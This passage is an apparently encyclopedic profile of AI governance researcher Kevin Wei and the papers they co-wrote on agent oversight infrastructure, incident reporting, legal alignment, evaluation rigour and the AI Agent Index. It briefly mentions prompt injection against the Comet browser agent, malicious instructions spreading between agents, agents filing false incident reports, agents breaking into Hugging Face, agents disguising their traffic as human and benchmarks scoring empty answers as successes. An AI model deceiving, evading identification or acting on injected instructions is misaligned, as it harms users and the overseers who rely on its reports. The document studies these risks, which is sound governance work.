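# Kevin Wei: career and research in AI governance and evaluation

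## Education, research posts and collaborators

Kevin Wei (he/they; Kevin L. Wei on some papers) is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and technical practices can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. As of August 2026, they were a Research Scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation with American and British arms, according to GovAI's *Kevin Wei* profile. They also hold an adjunct post at RAND, an American policy research institute, and are affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research programme at the University of Oxford. They have degrees in mathematics-statistics, global affairs, computing and law. They have co-written nearly all of their papers.

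At GovAI, Wei's stated interests are rigorous methods for AI evaluation, AI that follows the law, and AI governance more broadly. RAND describes a similar agenda that also includes private AI law, meaning how law between private parties, such as tort and property law, applies to AI.

Much of the work concerns general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models, which people can use for many different tasks. Wei and Heim (2026) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that this breadth makes harm harder to track. A language model can be involved in a financial scam, an election campaign and the accidental deletion of a company's code, whereas an aviation incident stays within aviation.

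An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions in open-ended environments, such as buying goods online. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots because agents act directly on things like flight-booking websites, while chatbots interact only with their users. It also distinguishes them from traditional software because agents can adapt to instructions that leave out many details. The paper describes an agent as a machine-learning model plus the parts that give it basic functions, such as memory. An agent commonly acts by sending commands to tools, such as a weather service. Each user's running copy, with its own history and tools, counts as a separate instance, and two instances of one agent may behave differently enough to justify different treatment.

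An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Companies and governments run evaluations to judge a model's capabilities and risks. Several of Wei's papers are about how to conduct and report these tests.

### Education

Wei holds a B.A. in mathematics-statistics from Columbia University, an M.A. in global affairs from Tsinghua University in Beijing, an M.S. from the Georgia Institute of Technology and a law degree (J.D.) from Harvard. They attended Tsinghua as a Schwarzman Scholar and researched Chinese AI policy, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kevin Wei* profile. RAND lists their languages as English and Mandarin Chinese.

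RAND says Wei has a master's in computer science from Georgia Tech, while GovAI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the law and national security website Lawfare say it is in machine learning. These may well be the same degree, since machine learning is a branch of computer science, but none of the four explains the difference in its profile of Wei.

Lawfare still lists Wei as a J.D. candidate, but that entry is out of date, since RAND and GovAI both list the degree as held. Neither gives a year. The *Kevin L. Wei* profile on Scholastica, a platform that scholars use to submit articles to journals, describes them as a graduate student at Harvard Law School and lists publications up to at least May 2025. Wei therefore probably finished the degree between mid-2025 and August 2026. They also used Scholastica to post a call for submissions to the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*.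 Their listed fields include empirical legal studies and computational social science, which fits the interviews and surveys among their papers.

### Research posts

Before these research posts, Wei was a senior program manager at a cloud company, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which does not name the company. The institutional profiles don't include the dates of that job or Wei's reasons for moving into AI governance.

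Their first documented post in the field was a Summer Fellowship at GovAI, which has worked since 2016 to help governments, companies and other institutions make better decisions about AI. GovAI spun out of Oxford University in 2021. It does research, gives advice, trains people and places them in jobs. In its *Annual Report 2023*, its director, Ben Garfinkel, said the training was needed because leading institutions felt pressure to act on AI but were struggling to hire or train experts. The fellows, who are early in their careers or new to the field, spend three months in Oxford working on one research project and meeting others in the field. GovAI took 24 of them in 2023, twice as many as the year before.

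Wei's project was the study of incident reporting that they later published with Lennart Heim. Wei and Heim write that the work began while Wei was a Summer Fellow, but they do not give the year. Their reference list includes web pages they accessed in September and October 2023, so the fellowship was most likely in the summer of 2023 or earlier.

From 2023 to 2025 Wei was a fellow at RAND, a nonprofit policy research institution. A J.D. normally takes three years, so the fellowship almost certainly overlapped with law school. Wei has stayed on as an adjunct technical analyst. RAND lists the post under its Technology and Security Policy Center, while GovAI lists the affiliation as the RAND Center for AI, Security, and Technology.

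Wei was also a visiting researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute says in *Our Research Agenda* that its purpose is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has evaluated the most advanced AI systems since November 2023 in areas that bear on national security and public safety. Of Wei's posts, this one is closest to the practice of testing models. Neither GovAI nor the Oxford initiative gives the dates of the post or describes what Wei did there.

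Wei's current post at GovAI is a visiting position with a fixed twelve-month term. Under GovAI's job description, Research Scholars may do policy, social science or technical research, advise policymakers, or start applied projects. Wei already held the post in August 2026, so the term will end by August 2027 unless GovAI extends it.

### Collaborators

RAND and Scholastica together list eight of Wei's papers. A ninth, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), surveys how law can guide the design of AI systems. Eight co-authors account for most of the overlap in authorship among the nine papers: Alan Chan, Markus Anderljung, Lennart Heim, Patricia Paskov, Carson Ezell, Chinmay Deshpande, Stephen Casper and Noam Kolt.

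| Paper | Year | Wei's place among the authors | Which of the eight took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Visibility into AI Agents* | 2024 | 4th of 12 | Chan, Ezell, Kolt, Heim, Anderljung |
| *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* | 2024 | 8th of more than 16 | Casper, Ezell, Kolt, Chan |
| *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* | 2024 | 1st of 4 | Ezell, Deshpande |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues) | 2025 | 2nd of 8 | Chan, Anderljung |
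| *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* | 2025 | 1st of 9 | Paskov, Deshpande |
| *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems* | 2025 | 1st of 4 | Paskov |
| *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* | 2025 | 3rd of 4 | None |
| *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* (Wei and Heim) | 2026 | 1st of 2 | Heim |
| *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt and colleagues) | 2026 | 16th of 17 | Kolt, Casper |

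Wei is first author on four of the nine papers, which in computer science usually means having done most of the work. Wei and Heim state that Wei was the primary author of their incident reporting paper and that Heim supervised, reviewed and edited. In the survey of law and AI, Kolt and colleagues name two lead authors and two core contributors, then list the other thirteen alphabetically, so Wei appears near the end only because of Wei's surname.

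The work on agents comes largely out of GovAI. Chan, a researcher there, is the first author of both agent papers and a co-author of the one on audits. Anderljung, also of GovAI, is the last author of both agent papers. He shares senior authorship of the 2025 paper, about technical systems outside an agent that shape its interactions and effects, with the philosopher Seth Lazar, then at the Australian National University, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who writes on law and AI. Nitarshan Rajkumar, then at Cambridge, also worked on both agent papers.

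Heim, like Wei, worked at both GovAI and RAND. He joined GovAI on a Winter Fellowship, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and became known for his work on compute governance, the use of computing hardware as a lever for AI policy. GovAI reported in 2024 that he had left to lead a technical governance team at RAND. He and Wei began the incident-reporting study at GovAI, completed it at RAND, and published it in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a large academic conference on AI. They thank Chan, Anderljung and Kolt, among others, for conversations and comments. Heim also co-wrote the 2024 paper on visibility, which is about what outsiders can learn about the agents in use.

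Paskov is Wei's main collaborator on evaluation. Wei led two papers with her, one on human baselines and one on agentic evaluations. Human baselines measure how people perform on a task, for comparison with an AI system's score. In agentic evaluations, the AI must complete a complex task by interacting with an environment instead of only answering questions. Deshpande worked on the baselines paper and, a year earlier, on Wei's study of regulatory capture, a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Ezell was second author of the capture study and contributed to the 2024 papers on agents and audits.

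Sophia Hatz led the survey of local officials, working with Noemi Dreksler, Wei and Baobao Zhang. None of Wei's three co-authors on it appears on the other eight papers. Dreksler has also co-written surveys of AI experts and of the public for GovAI.

Casper, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Kolt, of the Hebrew University, worked on both the 2024 paper on audits, which Casper led, and the survey of legal alignment, of which Kolt was a lead author. The survey's other authors include Lazar and Hadfield, who worked on the infrastructure paper; Anka Reuel of Stanford, who worked on the human baselines paper; and Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, who worked on the visibility paper.

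Wei's agenda includes legal alignment, which GovAI describes as building AI that follows the law. Kolt and colleagues define it as research on designing AI systems to operate according to legal rules, principles and methods. One approach is to design systems to comply with the content of the law. For example, a system marketing a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law formally applies to software. Another approach uses methods of legal interpretation, such as the canons judges use to read statutes, to decide what an ambiguous written principle requires of a model in a case its developers did not foresee. A third uses legal concepts as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable and able to cooperate.

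Kolt and colleagues argue for the field on grounds of legitimacy. Companies now write most of the rules that their models learn to follow, often with little public scrutiny, whereas in a democracy law ideally comes from open and accountable institutions. The survey leaves open whether legal concepts that presuppose a human mind, such as criminal intent, can apply to a machine. It also leaves open which country's law governs a system when its developer, its servers, its user and the people it affects are in different places. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum standard for acceptable behaviour, to be used with other methods of making AI safe and with legal regulation of the companies that build it.

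## Proposals for governing AI agents and reporting harm

When someone delegates a task to an AI agent, the people and companies the agent deals with often can't tell who sent it, what it is allowed to do or whom to contact if something goes wrong. Wei has co-written two papers on this problem and led a third on how to collect reports of harm from AI. All three propose designs and support them with reasoning and the record of similar systems in other fields, but none tests a design in use.

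### Visibility into agents in use

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues ask how outsiders could learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Tests before release can't fully show this, because users later connect agents to new tools and give them new goals. Some harms also take a long time to appear. For example, companies might use agents to screen CVs, conduct interviews and choose whom to hire. If the agents were biased, the worst effects might become clear only after many companies had used them for years.

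The paper assesses three measures. An identifier on an agent's outputs would show a bank or website that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's developers, permissions, test results and past incidents. Real-time monitoring would let the company running the agent, or a service the agent uses, spot a problem as it happens and step in. Activity logs would give investigators a record to work from afterwards.

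Monitoring doesn't require logs. A messaging app can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation, which may matter a lot to business customers with confidential material. However, monitoring can only catch problems that are detectable immediately, such as a breach of a spending limit. Detecting slow harms requires logs, which companies might have to keep long after the agent has stopped running.

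This is a serious privacy problem. If agents handle much of people's daily business, records about agents are in effect records about people, and governments or companies could use them for surveillance. Chan and colleagues would limit collection according to the risk of the activity and give each party only the detail it needs, such as summary statistics. They call for more research rather than immediate adoption. Their measures also work best when a company runs the agent on the user's behalf, because someone who runs a downloaded agent on their own hardware bypasses that company.

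### Agent infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues move from observing agents to shaping how they deal with others. Most research on safe agents changes the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions. Chan and colleagues argue that changing the agent won't be enough, partly because it is hard to make agents resist deliberate attacks.

The paper compares agents to drivers. Driver training makes roads safer, and so do traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras. Agent infrastructure is like this road equipment because it is outside the agent and affects how the agent interacts with everyone else. It can also support changes to the agent itself. Just as browsers warn users about websites that lack the secure protocol HTTPS, a certification system could warn people about agents that lack certain safeguards.

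Chan and colleagues describe nine tools for attributing an agent's actions to someone, shaping its interactions or responding to harm. Suppose, for example, that Maya asks her shopping agent to buy one office chair, and it orders twelve.

**Attribution.** The shop can't hold the agent responsible, because AI agents are not legal entities. Identity binding would verify who Maya is and link her identity to the agent or its actions. The shop wouldn't have to see her name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only if needed, for instance in a legal dispute. Certification would let the shop check claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use and how much it may do without human approval. An agent ID would identify the running copy Maya uses and point to its certificates. If her agent had created a second agent to place the order, the ID could connect the two.

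These tools could discourage whistleblowers by reducing anonymity, and a leak could expose people to harassment. Certifiers may not do their job. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one. Attackers could steal agent IDs or use them to pick out valuable targets.

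**Interaction.** The shop might take the order through an agent channel, which keeps agents' traffic separate from people's. If malicious instructions started spreading from agent to agent, the shop could close that channel while human customers kept buying. An oversight layer, which monitors an agent for actions that need attention and lets someone intervene, could prevent the mistake by asking Maya whether she really wants twelve chairs. People tend to ignore such alerts when there are too many. AI companies may also hesitate to let users restrict purchases that the companies profit from.

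Maya's agent could use a shared communication protocol to ask the shop's agent to change the order. A commitment device would make an agreement between them enforceable. For example, an escrow service could hold the payment until the right number of chairs arrived. Smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically, can do this for purely digital transactions, but for chairs the software would need reliable information about what was delivered. Protocols can also carry spam and malicious instructions, and an agent that misunderstands its user may commit money to something the user doesn't want.

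**Response.** If the order goes through, Maya or the shop could file an incident report. The shop's agent could file one too, an option Chan and colleagues add to earlier proposals, including Wei and Heim's. Reports from agents could reveal problems with other agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors them. But agents can write convincing false reports, so the system would need a way to filter those out.

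A rollback would cancel the order and return the money, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. It could not undo some harms, such as an injury caused by a robot. Easy refunds would also give Maya and the agent's developer less reason to prevent mistakes, because the shop would bear the cost. The paper suggests insurance as a remedy, with users paying premiums or part of each loss.

### Adoption and progress by 2026

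Oversight layers and rollbacks would be useful even if few companies adopted them. But an agent ID is useless to a shop that can't recognise it, and two agents can communicate only if they use the same protocol. This need for wide adoption favours large companies with existing networks, even when a smaller competitor has a better design. A dominant company may also benefit from keeping its system incompatible with others.

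A bad design would be hard to replace once it was widely adopted. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet but doesn't verify the routes they announce. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies routes.

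The paper doesn't rank the nine tools, and it acknowledges that they don't settle who is liable. Knowing that Maya's agent placed the order doesn't determine whether Maya, the developer or the shop should pay for the mistake.

By mid-2026, developers had made the most progress on identification. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud offered identity services for agents, and communication protocols that work across organisations were emerging. Tools for detecting and remedying harm were less mature, and most worked only within individual systems.

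Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that victims have no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the account that deployed it. Investigators can trace agents case by case, but that is too slow for large numbers of incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face could see the attack but had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

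Chocron and colleagues propose placing distinctive content where the agent will read it, then asking the company that hosts the underlying model to search its logs. In their experiments, detection was near-perfect when the agent's operator wasn't trying to evade it. This is stronger evidence than either of Wei's agent papers offers for its proposals. But the method relies on logs linked to users' accounts, the kind of record that raised privacy concerns in the 2024 paper.

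### How to design an incident reporting system

Wei and Heim look at incident reporting in much more detail, and for general-purpose AI as a whole. They define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. They focus on harm to people's safety or rights and exclude security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system.

They first chose nine US industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then drew on the literature on these industries and on AI governance to develop a framework with seven dimensions. Finally, they used the framework to classify particular reporting systems and look for best or common practices.

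| Dimension | Main options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning how to prevent harm, or holding someone accountable for it |
| Who submits and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or required by law |
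| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

A hazard is a flaw in the system, and it becomes a situation when outside conditions make the flaw matter. A situation may lead to an incident, which is either a near miss or actual harm. Near misses are especially useful for learning because they are so common. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

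Wei and Heim picked industries with robust reporting, so their cases are more useful for learning how to build a reporting system than for estimating how often such systems fail. They don't compare costs and benefits, and they accept that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

### Learning and accountability

A reporting system can help an industry learn from its mistakes or help a regulator hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. People are more likely to admit mistakes if they won't be punished, but a regulator needs to know who was responsible and be able to act.

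The Aviation Safety Reporting System is an example of a reporting system designed for learning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can penalise people who break its rules, so they have reason not to tell it about their own errors. The FAA therefore had NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the system. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the design. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

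The same protections make it a poor tool for accountability, because investigators may be unable to follow up on an anonymous report. Systems meant for accountability usually require companies to report serious harm directly to a regulator. A 2023 study that Wei and Heim cite offers some evidence that this works. It found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general.

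Such rules need precise wording. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there failed to report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Carmakers also exploited unclear rules about which safety-defect documents they had to hand over.

The paper proposes considering separate systems for AI. One could let companies share information voluntarily, without fear of punishment. Another could let members of the public report harm to a regulator with the power to investigate.

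### Lessons from aviation and pesticides

The case for copying the aviation system is weaker than that system's reputation suggests. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, so having a neutral operator was not enough to persuade most companies to take part.

Wei and Heim give several reasons to expect similar trouble with AI. Developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship with AI companies could lead to regulatory capture. The principle of separating the people who collect reports from those who punish seems most likely to carry over, though it too is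 untested for AI.

Pesticides resemble general-purpose AI more closely in that they pass through complicated supply chains and can harm people far from the original user, so no single group sees all the harm. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres, state governments and federal agencies all contribute to reporting. AI may need similarly broad reporting, especially from companies that deal directly with users. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency.

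But pesticide reporting draws on existing medical and agricultural institutions. There is no agreed way to classify or investigate AI incidents, and some of AI's harms, such as psychological manipulation, don't fit traditional safety science. More reporting channels can also create confusion. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. One remedy is a single point of contact that forwards each report to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's National Response Center does for pollution and rail accidents.

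As of July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China requires AI providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents to national regulators, but that duty had not yet taken effect. California and New York were considering bills that would require reports of certain incidents. Both states have since enacted AI safety laws, which Kolt and colleagues discuss in their 2026 survey, so the count of two is probably out of date.

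### Law as a guide to AI design

The survey of legal alignment that Wei co-wrote with Kolt and colleagues is mainly about changing AI systems themselves. In the traffic analogy, this is closer to driver training than to traffic lights. One of the survey's examples is an AI personal assistant that can spend its user's money. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, would require a human in that role to stay within their authority and sometimes to ask for clarification. An AI assistant following the same rules should have checked with Maya before ordering twelve chairs.

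Kolt and colleagues suggest testing how often assistants exceed their authority and how often they ask for clarification. They also want outside systems to support legal alignment, including ways to identify AI systems and report incidents when they break legal rules. The survey cites some early tests of whether AI systems comply with particular laws, but mostly describes research that remains to be done. Legal alignment leaves ordinary liability law to determine who pays for the chairs.

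## Studies of how AI systems are tested and documented

Wei has written about how to design and report evaluations of AI systems, and has helped compile two surveys of what developers publish about their AI agents. Evaluations can reveal problems earlier than incident reports, which are written after something has gone wrong or nearly has, but only if they measure the right thing and readers can tell what the scores mean.

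### Evaluations for policymakers

In May 2025, Wei gave a short talk in Washington titled *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, about making evaluations useful to people in government. Wei, then a fellow at RAND, was standing in for a colleague, Ella Guest, and credited Guest with the slides. The talk is therefore better evidence of how RAND's evaluation team worked than of Wei's own views.

Wei recommended testing capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on. The results might bear on an existing policy, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or point to a promising new one. Wei accepted that the capability tested might not be the most worrying one in isolation. In the talk, Wei didn't discuss the drawback that a serious risk could go untested because officials aren't interested in it yet.

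RAND's team ranks the methods evaluators can choose from by how realistic they are, and the more realistic methods take more money, time and expertise. Multiple-choice tests are the least realistic, followed by open-ended questions, which the model answers in its own words. Long-form tasks are more realistic than both and require the model to reach a complex goal through many steps with little or no human help. Wei credited this type of test to the UK AI Security Institute.

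Human uplift studies are at the top. They measure how much an AI model improves people's performance. Researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without the model, then compare the results. Wei gave the example of RAND's work on whether access to AI models would make it easier for a malicious person to create a bioweapon.

Inexpensive tests let RAND compare many models at once but can give misleading results. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They note that multiple-choice questions can contain clues to the answers, and that scores on them may not reliably predict how well a model answers open-ended questions.

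Wei's last recommendation was that evaluators explain what a score means for the real world by tying it to a specific account of how harm could happen, and preferably to a threshold at which someone would act. STREAM, which Wei did not write, gives an invented example in which a developer says in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it can, because helping in a real laboratory is harder than passing the test.

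The talk offers sensible advice but no evidence that evaluations designed this way have changed any policy.

### Human baselines

The undergraduates' 60% is a human baseline. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether a model that scored 55% was doing well or badly.

Wei is the first author of the position paper *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency (With Recommendations & Reporting Checklist)*, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). RAND lists Paskov, Reuel, Deshpande, Rachel Calcott, Evie Coxon, Xavier Roberts-Gaal, Michael J Byun and Sunishchal Dev as co-authors. McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to the paper for further guidance.

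STREAM requires developers that report a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Another invented example shows why these details matter. Fifteen scientists with PhDs average 62% on a biology test. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 72%, so a model that scored 65% would not clearly have beaten them. The scientists also do better in their own fields. Microbiologists average 71% on questions about modifying pathogens but only 58% on questions about delivering them, so a claim that a model "outperforms experts" may depend on which experts answered which questions.

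Recruitment can skew the sample. Thirteen of the 15 scientists work in the United States, and some joined because earlier participants recommended them. STREAM calls for developers to disclose such details so that readers can judge whether the group represents experts in general.

Test conditions also affect human scores. The scientists have eight hours, can use the internet but not AI assistants, and earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. People who are rushed, unmotivated or without their usual tools may score well below their ability, which makes the model look more capable, and more dangerous, than it would against a fair baseline. Developers must also disclose any differences between the human and model tests, for example if people answered only some of the questions that the model answered.

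Sometimes a human baseline isn't feasible or useful. The law may make it hard to recruit people for a test on weapons, or models may already far outperform experts. A developer can compare its model with other models instead, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can hide a dangerous level of ability when all the models are improving. Wei raised a similar concern in the talk, that small increases in ability from one release to the next can add up to a large one without anyone reacting.

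STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could follow every rule and still report a badly flawed test, though outsiders would be more likely to spot the flaws.

### Agentic evaluations

The long-form tasks on RAND's ladder are usually agentic evaluations, because the model has to act as well as answer questions. Wei, Guth and colleagues (2025) say in *Methodological Challenges in Agentic Evaluations of AI Systems*, a work-in-progress paper for an ICML workshop, that no earlier work had explored the methodological problems of these tests. They set out to define agentic evaluation formally, survey and analyse its problems, and discuss the implications for AI governance. They want such tests to be valid, reliable, replicable and efficient.

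Suppose a researcher builds a mock online shop to test whether Maya's shopping agent can buy one office chair. The test is valid if it measures what the researcher wants to know. A test that checks only whether the agent placed an order is not valid, because an agent that buys twelve chairs would pass. The test is reliable if repeated runs give consistent results, and replicable if another team can follow the same method and reach the same result. Its efficiency depends on how much money, time and computing power it takes to get an answer.

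Other researchers have shown that these problems affect widely used tests. In *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes and that SWE-bench Verified didn't check agents' work on software thoroughly enough. Such errors can make an agent's performance look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms. Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for avoiding them, and applying it to a complicated cybersecurity test reduced overestimation of performance by 33%.

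Consistency is also hard to achieve because, according to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), test results are highly sensitive to the wording of instructions, randomness in the model's output and changes in the agent's tools or surroundings. A test on the live web may be impossible to repeat exactly, because websites change. The survey recommends running each test several times with different wordings, recording everything the agent does and reporting any human help, instead of publishing the best run.

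Wei also wrote, with Paskov and others, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which gives evaluators preliminary, practical advice on testing general-purpose AI, from designing tests to documenting them. It borrows practices from fields such as psychology, economics and biology, which have more experience of running experiments on people.

### What auditors can see

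The quality of a test also depends on what the tester can examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), an early paper on this subject that Wei co-authored with many others, compares different kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only give the system inputs and look at its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's inner workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Outside-the-box access provides background information, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

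As of early 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly relied on black-box access, which lets auditors query a model and see only its outputs. Casper and colleagues concluded that white-box access (to a model's internals, such as its weights) and outside-the-box access (to information such as its training data and documentation) allow much closer scrutiny, and that auditors should disclose what access they had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) later argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, but did not settle when auditors need more.

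### The AI Agent Index

Wei worked on both editions of the AI Agent Index, a public database of what developers publish about their AI agents. Most people who use or regulate these agents have no special access and rely on that published information.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 agents as of the end of 2024. Wei was one of its 15 authors. Developers were fairly open about how their agents worked. Of the 67 agents, 70% had public documentation and 49% had public code, but only 13 had a published safety policy. Five had published results from the developer's own safety tests, and six had published results from outside safety tests.

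The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers fewer agents in more depth. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found 95 candidates with the help of AI research tools and narrowed them to 30. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge led the project, and Casper and Kolt supervised it. Wei was one of six equal contributors, who helped record and organise information about each agent.

To qualify, an agent had to pursue complex goals with limited human oversight, act directly on its surroundings and handle a range of tasks. It had to be available to the public and usable without engineering skills. The agent or its developer also had to be prominent, for example because the developer was worth at least $1 billion. Twelve of the 30 agents are chat applications with tools, such as Claude Code. Five, such as Perplexity's Comet, mainly operate web browsers or other software on a computer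 or phone. The other 13 are business platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, on which customers build their own agents.

The team filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each member handled the same fields for every agent, which made the entries more consistent, and a second person reviewed each entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct mistakes. About 23% replied, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

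The team found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Safety was one of the worst-documented areas, with no public information for 135 of its 240 fields. The share of safety fields without public information was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

| What the team found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
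| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results from tests of the agent's capabilities | 9 |
| Stable technical details that let websites identify the agent | 7 |
| Safety evaluations of the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety evaluations are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count is somewhat generous, since Claude Code's entry relies on a section about agentic misuse in the safety report for its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate case study, Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated report.

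An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as its underlying model, so testing the model alone isn't enough. Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, often made by a different company from the one selling the agent. On HubSpot's platform, for instance, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the software around it and the customer decides what the agent does. None of them sees the whole system, so it is hard to say who should test it.

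The lack of safety information matters most for agents that act with little supervision. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and only the same four have disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself. Comet, one of the most autonomous agents in the Index, carries out a user's task without asking for approval along the way. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. Security researchers had already shown that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as instructions.

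The Index also shows that agents were far from having the kind of identification Chan and colleagues propose in their work on agent infrastructure. For 21 of the 30 agents, the team found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six agents were designed to make their web traffic look like that of ordinary human users. Only ChatGPT Agent digitally signed its requests, which lets websites verify where they came from.

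### How far the Index can be trusted

Staufer and colleagues read public documents and tried some demonstrations, but they ran no tests on the agents. They marked a field "None found" when they found no information, to distinguish it from cases where they could confirm that something didn't exist. A developer with "None found" in a safety field may still have done safety work and kept the results private, or published them somewhere the team didn't look. The team searched in English and Mandarin, so it may have missed documents in other languages.

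Some publicity for the Index blurred this distinction. In *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the University of Cambridge described developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which assumes that the evidence exists. Staufer was more careful in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), saying of the newer, more autonomous agents that "we don't see more information on the safety of these systems". The Index supports that statement well because the team searched systematically and invited the companies to fill the gaps, so an ordinary customer probably wouldn't find much more.

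The two editions can't show whether developers became more or less open during 2025, because the second used different selection rules and kept only nine of the original fields unchanged. Its lower response rate may also be due to the choice of agents, since the first edition included many academic projects, whose developers were more willing to reply.

The 30 agents don't represent the whole market. The selection favours large companies and popular products, and leaves out specialised agents and those that AI companies use only internally. The entries describe agents as of December 31, 2025, so they don't cover later releases or anything developers have published since.

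Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require specific disclosures. Their findings support the first claim more directly than the second, since they didn't study mandatory disclosure. Casper and colleagues had warned in the first edition that developers could game an index by publishing selective or superficial information, which was one reason they didn't give companies scores. Developers could do the same if the law required them to fill in the same fields, unless someone checked the answers.

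## Interviews and surveys about AI policy

Wei led an interview study of industry influence on American AI policy in early 2024, and helped run a survey of local officials' views on regulation before and after the release of ChatGPT. Industry influence and officials' views both affect whether governments require AI companies to disclose more.

### What counts as regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy outcome as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that companies had nothing to do with, good laws that they lobbied for, and lobbying that fails.

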